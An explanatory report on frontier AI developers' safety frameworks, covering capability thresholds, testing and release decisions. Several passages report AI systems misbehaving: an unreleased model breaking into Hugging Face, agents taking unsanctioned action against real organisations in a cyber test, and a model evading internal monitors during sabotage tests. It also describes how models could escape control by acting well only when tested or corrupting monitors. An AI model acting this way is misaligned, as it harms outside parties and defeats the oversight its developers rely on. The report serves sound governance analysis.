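# Common Industry Practices for Managing AI Risk and Sharing Models

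## How company safety frameworks and joint pledges came about

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its day. That level rises quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were at the frontier in mid-2023, but both would look modest now. The companies that train such models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, though each calls it by a different name. The idea came from a research nonprofit in 2023 and spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

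### Who can reach a model, and who bears the risk

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. At first, only the developer's own staff can do this. They use the new model for coding and research, often well before any release, a practice known as internal deployment. When the company opens the model to customers, it usually keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. This lets the company check requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts.

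A developer gives up control over a model when it makes an open-weight release, publishing the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, points out that people can use and change such a model without the developer's oversight. Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same.

Customers who distrust a model can avoid it, but this doesn't protect them or anyone else from people who misuse it. An attacker could use a model to break into the network of a hospital that has no agreement with the developer and had no say in how carefully the model was tested. Some harm of this kind is already routine. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

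A model can pose risks before it is released. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in the summer of 2026, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. The company's chief scientist said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, has separate sections on safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

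Safety frameworks deal with extreme harms. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI counts risks from developing and storing a model as well as from using it. Before a release, the developer is often the only one able to know how close a model comes to making such an incident possible. This is a large part of the case for publishing a framework, since outsiders who cannot test the model can still read what the company has said it will do and complain if it does something else.

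### How a framework works

A hypothetical company first identifies a threat to water supplies, in which someone with no training in industrial systems uses its model to shut down a town's treatment plant. It then decides that the model needs stronger protection once it can take over a common type of plant control system with only a beginner's help. Engineers build a replica of such a system and let the model attack it twenty times, and it gets in six times. The company therefore adds a filter that refuses requests of this kind and tightens security around the model's weights. Testers then try to write prompts that get past the filter, and one succeeds in an afternoon. Under its framework, the company must now delay the release until the filter works.

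Real frameworks call the path from the beginner to the dry taps a threat model, and the level of ability that triggers extra protection a capability threshold. Most of the difficulty is in deciding details that the example leaves out, such as who counts as a beginner, how hard the engineers should push the model in the test, and how many afternoons a filter must hold up. The people who decide these details nearly always work for the developer.

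Not every company includes all the steps. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks it knew of. All twelve companies describe safeguards for models in use, and eleven describe security for the weights. Only nine define capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development, a more demanding promise because it can halt work on a model that no customer has seen. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has neither thresholds nor conditions for stopping, and the risks it lists are malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR still counts Cohere's document as a frontier safety policy, so readers who see only the total of twelve may overestimate how much the companies have in common.

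Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. None of the three companies had shown that a model could give such help.

### The pledges of 2023

In July 2023, before there were safety frameworks, several AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find faults, and to bring in outside experts to help. They would test whether a model could hack computer systems, copy itself, or help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They would also report publicly on what their models could and could not do, reward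 outsiders who found weaknesses, and help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. They agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and give access only to staff whose work required it. A further White House accord followed in 2026.

Those of the eight commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they covered no existing product. The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. They did not say in any of the eight what they would do if a test went badly. A company could find that its model gave real help to a weapon-maker, publish a report on the finding, release the model anyway, and still meet the letter of its red-teaming and reporting pledges.

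One of the eight commitments was to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. The Frontier Model Forum launched the same month. OpenAI started it with other leading developers, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and OpenAI describes it as a nonprofit supported by leading AI labs and industry partners. Rival companies could use the forum to compare threat models and working methods, but each member still decided what to do about its own models.

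In 2023, METR introduced the concept of a rule that ties test results to action. Anthropic was the first to adopt it, and published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. The company defined levels of capability and, for each, the protections it would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It called these protections AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

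In an October 2024 entry in its online version history, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its goal for the policy's first year had been to offer an example that others might draw from. By then, other companies had policies of their own, including Anthropic's main rivals. OpenAI (2023) had introduced its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, in a version marked "Beta", as a "living document" for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind had followed with version 1.0 of *The Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, which made it the third frontier developer with such a policy.

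### Seoul, and the slow arrival of the documents

Until then, each company decided for itself whether to write a framework. At the AI Seoul Summit, also in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. The twenty include companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models, is not one of them.

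Companies took a while to publish their frameworks. The number with one more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve by Bengio and colleagues' count, which suggests that only about five had one when the year began. A year and a half after Seoul, twelve of the twenty signatories had done what they promised, on METR's fairly generous reading of what counts. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the quality of all twelve frameworks.

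### The frameworks in late 2026

Since METR's count, at least five of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks, and OpenAI has added a second document. Law is one reason. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a European Union code of practice calls for something similar. As the deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a regular assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2026). xAI (2025) dropped the title Risk Management Framework and stated at the top of the new document that it complies with the California act. The company has since updated that document (xAI, 2026).

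OpenAI explains how it meets the Californian and European rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains its own statement of how it handles the gravest risks. The two overlap but can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the laws' computing-power thresholds. Microsoft also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it expects to revise significantly over time.

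Other changes go beyond compliance. Anthropic (2026) attributed its February 2026 rewrite of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* to what it had learned over more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version added regular risk reports, in which the company quantifies risk across all its deployed models. Four smaller revisions followed by July, the last being version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Meta's earlier framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta presented in April as a more rigorous successor, added loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) revises a version published only seven months earlier.

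The table below gives the document that METR listed in December 2025 for each of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. Any of the six may have revised its document since, and signatories that had no framework at that time may have published one.

| Company | Document in December 2025 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
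| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Version 2, 15 April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework added 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 version |
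| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As in December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | As in December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | As in December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | As in December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | As in December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | As in December 2025 |

OpenAI's entry is the most likely to change next. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the highest cyber threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company announced that the framework no longer covered enough. Constantin calls the coming change a rewrite, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the word "evolve" and describes a broader approach that connects monitoring, alignment and security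 from training onwards.

All twelve companies' frameworks provide for updates of this sort, and some companies update theirs often. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Readers can therefore check a claim about Anthropic's commitments only if it specifies the policy version.

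## Defining the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards

Capability thresholds are based on whether a model has the abilities needed to kill thousands of people. Companies test for these abilities because no test can show how likely the model is to help someone commit such a crime.

Google DeepMind describes the method most briefly. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of them. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

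Meta explains more of its reasoning. It wants to prevent, among other outcomes, the automated exploitation of critical flaws in popular software that causes large-scale casualties or financial loss. In the threat scenario for this outcome, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply. From this scenario, Meta derives an ability that engineers can test for before any harm occurs: reliably finding and exploiting weaknesses in large, real codebases. Meta starts from outcomes because they change less than models do. For security reasons, it doesn't publish the full steps of its scenarios, so outsiders cannot check that it has picked the right abilities.

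Companies also need a rule for which threats deserve this treatment. OpenAI tracks a threat in its Preparedness Framework only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a severe outcome. The outcome must also be impossible to achieve with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses nearly the same list. The last condition excludes many slow harms, which Meta says it handles through other safety processes.

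OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An attack that killed 500 people would not meet this threshold, though its death toll would be ten times the 50-death threshold in the company's other framework.

### The threats that most frameworks cover

Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set capability thresholds. METR also listed the threats in each framework, including those without a threshold. Biological or chemical weapons appear in eleven frameworks, cyberattacks in ten and automated AI research in six. Automated research does no direct damage, but Anthropic points out that it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

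The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on much the same threats: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that by February 2026 every member had a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

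Naming a threat is easier than setting a threshold for it. METR listed cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, yet none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is for cyberattacks. Anthropic does not think the danger is small. In a June proposal for legal duties on AI developers, Anthropic (2026) included offensive cyber operations among the four kinds of risk those duties should cover. For now, a model that could break into well-defended networks would cross a threshold at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not at Anthropic unless it also had another dangerous ability.

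### Manipulation and loss of control

On METR's list, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included manipulation. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company calls this exploratory. OpenAI includes manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework but sets no levels for it. It thinks watching for influence campaigns after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

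More companies now cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system. On METR's list, Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI covered it or the closely related problem of misalignment. Meta and OpenAI added it in spring 2026. Meta looks for the failure of two means of control that it has today, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that might result. A model could defeat these controls by behaving well only when it can tell that it is being tested, or by corrupting its monitors.

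OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers, most of which it also calls exploratory. A Tier 2 model does work broadly equal to a human expert's and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's September 2026 model, sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks in tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring. Whether Astra belongs in Tier 2 may therefore depend on how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so reliably.

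### A known biological weapon under five frameworks

Suppose a model can guide someone with a biology degree through making and releasing a known pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The graduate could not have done this with textbooks and a search engine. The table shows where the model would fall under five companies' frameworks. Microsoft's row uses the wording that METR reproduced in December 2025. Microsoft has since published a new version of its framework, which still tracks help with weapons of this kind.

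| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Where the model falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Threshold for non-novel weapons |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | High, the lower of two levels |
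| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people, for example with a science education | Develop and deliver a known weapon | High, the third of four levels |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex biological or chemical work towards a known weapon | High, the middle of three levels |

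The five companies define the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards in much the same way, though their wording differs. The Frontier Model Forum observed in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that the companies' biosafety thresholds are typically slight variations on one core threshold. Anthropic writes of "significantly" helping, OpenAI of "meaningful" assistance and Meta of "substantially" contributing. None of them quantifies its term, so the people who read the test results have to decide what it means.

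The companies could classify the model differently if the example changed slightly. If the model helped the graduate grow the pathogen but not spread it, it would still be High under OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating a threat. Anthropic's and Microsoft's thresholds refer to both making and using a weapon, so on a literal reading the model would meet neither threshold.

The companies would divide differently over a radiological bomb than over the pathogen. Google DeepMind and Microsoft count radiological weapons together with biological ones. Anthropic did so in version 2.2, but version 3.4 names only chemical and biological weapons, as do Meta's thresholds and OpenAI's High level. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological threats on a separate list for further research.

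The size of the attack matters too. A weapon that could kill thirty people would probably fall outside Anthropic's threshold, which requires the potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind would probably assign the model to its Tracked Capability Level, a lower level it added in April 2026 for significant but not severe harm. It would still review the model's safeguards before release but not require a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

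Microsoft's risk ratings depend heavily on the user's education. Microsoft would raise a model from High to Critical if it made a known weapon much easier for someone with little skill to produce. OpenAI would keep the same model at High, because it reserves Critical for highly dangerous new threats and for production without human help.

A rival's release of a model that gives the same assistance does not change the thresholds at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. But if similar models are already public with few safeguards, Google DeepMind may decide that releasing its own adds little risk.

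The companies differ most over new weapons. If a model enabled an expert to create a highly dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI's framework would require the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. For a comparable model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats it finds most concerning.

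### Anthropic's four thresholds

In version 3.4, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

| Threshold | What the AI can do, or how people use it | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls, attack testing and security | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
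| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for one of the few specialists a well-funded team would need to create a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Work with sensitive assets and enough autonomy and stealth that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
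| Automated research in key fields | Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Neither state-backed users, company insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

The misalignment threshold concerns AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and it depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. A model that answers customers' questions might fall below the threshold but would cross it if a company let it write the training code for its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside large AI companies, where a model could influence the training of later models and tamper with the evidence of its own safety. Google DeepMind's comparable threshold, for stealth and awareness of surroundings,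 depends only on the model's abilities.

The last column departs from Anthropic's earlier policy, which matched each threshold with a set of required safeguards. Anthropic now asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, because it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough. This lets the company use better tests as researchers develop them. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A "strong argument" is also much harder for outsiders to check than a list of required safeguards.

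### Measuring a speed-up in AI research

The automated research threshold extends to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company will also consider it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

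Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it, because gains multiply from year to year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which the computing power used for training grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in effective scale. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which would take only one year at double speed.

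This is a demanding test, partly because AI researchers cannot produce chips and power stations at will. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to bring the combined gain to 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Anthropic cautions that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

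OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is higher than Anthropic's. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. If a normal year matched Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one would be a 59,049-fold gain. If AI tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic would be past its threshold, but OpenAI could still be well short of its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind gives no figure and refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so it would have to judge whether a tripling qualified.

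Waiting for measured progress delays the warning, because no one can measure faster research until it has happened. Anthropic therefore counts a doubling that it expects as well as one it observes. OpenAI's alternative test, which should give earlier warning, is whether an AI agent does research better than any human scientist.

### What happens at the top of the scale

OpenAI published its current cyber thresholds in April 2025. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,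 called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

Less than a year and a half later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Among other things, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The threshold calls for "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far these results would carry over to others. It chose the stricter level, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

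The designation leaves OpenAI with no higher cyber threshold. Tier 3, the top cyber tier in its Frontier Governance Framework, is worded almost exactly like Critical. The European Union's code of practice, as METR quotes it, calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached. Unless OpenAI adds another tier or redefines its existing ones, it will not meet that requirement for cyberattacks with Astra.

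### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

A capability threshold defines when a company must add safeguards, but not how effective they must be. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind promises to reduce it to "an acceptable level". An engineer couldn't use either phrase to decide whether a filter that stops nine out of ten attackers is good enough.

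Industries that deal with rare but deadly accidents often start instead with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept. In aviation, for example, safety standards call for airliners designed so that engineers expect fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Designers can then calculate how reliable each system has to be.

An AI developer could do something similar with two linked measurements. A risk indicator, such as a score on a biology test, would measure how dangerous the model is without safeguards. A control indicator, such as the share of attackers that a filter stops, would measure how well the safeguards work. For each value of the risk indicator, the developer would use its risk tolerance to calculate the lowest acceptable value of the control indicator.

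Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model leads to a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that 20 people a year will try to use the model to carry out such an attack, and that without safeguards each would have a 1 in 100 chance of success. The expected number of attacks is then 0.2 a year, 200 times the limit, so the safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If a later model raised each person's chance to 1 in 20, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9%, so the company could not assume that its old filter was still sufficient.

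The method would also let outsiders object to something specific, whether the tolerance, the estimates or the test of the filter. At present they often cannot. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies two obstacles: discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify, and companies put off specifying details.

The usual reply is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities. Aircraft engineers have decades of flights and component failures to learn from, while AI developers have no comparable record of mass-casualty attacks. If only 2 people a year tried, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the company in the example would need to stop 50% of attempts instead of 99.5%, and no one can check either of those guesses. For biosafety, the Frontier Model Forum's brief favours capability thresholds over direct risk thresholds, calling them a "compelling compromise".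 It also supports testing whether a model would enable an attacker to carry out a defined scenario, which brings the test closer to the eventual harm without requiring developers to forecast the number of attackers.

This is a good reason to distrust a precise risk calculation, but a weaker reason not to state a risk tolerance. A company can decide how much risk to accept before it knows how much risk it is running. OpenAI does report, in its Frontier Governance Framework, that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It publishes a threshold for severity but not an acceptable probability.

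Meta has published some of the numbers that such a method would need. To assess risk, it gives the model ten tries at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and moves on to harder tests. This is a sensitive test, because a model that solves a puzzle on only 13% of its tries has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. For controls, Meta's example is a biology test on which the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each of a set of typical attacks.

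These figures can't be compared directly, since one concerns hacking and the other biology. Meta doesn't derive either from a stated level of acceptable risk. A model under attack could give unsafe answers to 60% of the biology requests and still pass, and Meta doesn't explain why that is acceptable. Meta may set stricter requirements for a more dangerous model, but its framework contains no method for calculating how much stricter they should be.

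## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

Testing usually starts with cheap automated tests that staff can repeat on every new version of a model. If the scores are worrying, experts probe the model by hand, and researchers sometimes run trials to see how much it helps people. A small group inside the company then reads the results and decides whether the model has reached a threshold. In the frameworks METR compared, Microsoft, Meta and G42 plan deeper tests only if early ones raise concerns.

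### Automated tests and expert probing

An automated test gives the model a fixed set of problems and scores the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes one with 156 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Scientists with doctorates wrote 52 procedures they had used, then introduced realistic mistakes for the model to diagnose. OpenAI gave the test to twelve other experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold, which Astra exceeded with a score of 48.4%.

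The result is good evidence that Astra has practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. It is weaker evidence that a beginner could use that knowledge, because specialists wrote the questions and a beginner might not know what to ask.

A model can also score well by recalling published flaws. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. On one problem, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

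Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired the two hacking tests it used for its High threshold because recent models score too well on them, and it may soon retire the laboratory test for the same reason.

Experts can choose more realistic targets and follow up on whatever the model finds. OpenAI's specialists tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and the results contributed to its Critical rating. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group.

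Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reported success against targets it called hardened. Both reports can be right, since testers can harden a system to different degrees. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, so the rating depended partly on which targets OpenAI considered hardened enough. Failures are even harder to interpret, because a patient attacker might get something dangerous out of a model in a year even if experts get nothing in a week.

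### Trials with people

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without it, then compare how many in each group complete a task. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a harmless task that needs similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Novices attempted tasks modelled on reverse genetics, in which scientists start from a known genetic sequence. Access to language models did not improve their completion of three tasks in sequence, which the researchers had chosen as the main outcome before the trial began.

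The result is less reassuring than it sounds because very few people in either group finished the sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 80 people and that 4 finish without a model and 8 with one. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in more than a quarter of such trials. Researchers could therefore easily miss a real doubling of the success rate, which could mean twice as many successful attacks.

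The trial's exploratory results were less reassuring. Participants with language models found it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures. But participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, perhaps because sterile technique and what healthy cells look like are easier to learn by watching. The researchers also suggest that more training in using the models might have changed the outcome.

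A long trial is of limited use in deciding whether to release a model. This trial tested models from mid-2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, when developers already had newer models to assess.

Studies done on a computer are easier to run. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer computing tasks, typically one each. A study like this can cover many areas of biology, but it cannot show whether the participants could keep cells alive.

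### Getting the most out of a model

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not bring that ability out. Their effort to bring it out is called elicitation, and it can change a result greatly. Astra's score on the laboratory test rises from 48.4% to 63.5% when OpenAI adjusts for the questions the model refused.

To get around refusals, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Sometimes the ordinary model performs better. On a test of predicting how proteins behave, OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

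Testers also give the model tools, such as the ability to run programs, and write software that helps it plan and keep track of long tasks. They may train it further on the kind of task in the test. They then decide how many attempts to allow. ExploitBench allows five at each flaw and gives credit for anything the model achieves in any of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed which tasks AI agents could solve and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving.

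How much effort a company should put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on the attackers it has in mind. Microsoft bases its effort on the resources the attackers in its threat models would have. OpenAI's framework calls for extra training before testing any model whose weights the company plans to release, since outsiders could do the same training. OpenAI treats the result of even a thorough effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do.

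In December 2025, METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI had none. The seven varied in detail. Amazon promised "maximal capability evaluations", while Anthropic specified a minimum amount of extra training and said it would test models without the safety training that might hide their abilities. A company with no such commitment could make little effort to draw out a model's abilities and still truthfully report a low score.

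Demanding tests carry their own risks. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in happened while AI agents were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. In 2026, agents in a routine AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### When to test, and how much margin to leave

METR counted nine of twelve frameworks that set out when the company will test, all except those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI. Microsoft runs its initial tests during the main phase of training, after it, and again before deployment, then repeats them at least every six months. Naver aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Testing only before release would be too late for risks from internal deployment, which can begin during training.

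A model can become more dangerous between tests, even if nobody retrains it, because people find better ways to use it. A company therefore needs a large enough margin that a model that passes today will probably still be below the threshold at the next test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required models to be "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. It called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective scale, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of improvements in extra training and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

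A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example of normal progress, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four months. A company that tested only every six months could then use up its margin before the next test.

### Deciding on incomplete evidence

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI says its leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The group rarely has proof that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold, so a lot depends on what the company does when it is unsure.

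Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its tests would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Of 100 such models, 30 would have the ability, and 6 of those would pass the tests along with the 70 that lack it. So if the model passes, there is still about an 8% chance (6 in 76) that it has the ability.

A company that adds safeguards only when tests show a model is dangerous would release this one without them. If the company instead required evidence that a model is safe, it would have to decide whether an 8% chance of danger is low enough. If not, it could add safeguards or improve its tests. If the model passed tests that catch 98% of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous would fall below 1%.

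OpenAI followed the more cautious rule when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests showed large advances. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and tests.

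OpenAI did not announce that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, 25 days later. If it had waited for that conclusion, it could have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls. It released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had followed the same rule in 2025, when they strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons.

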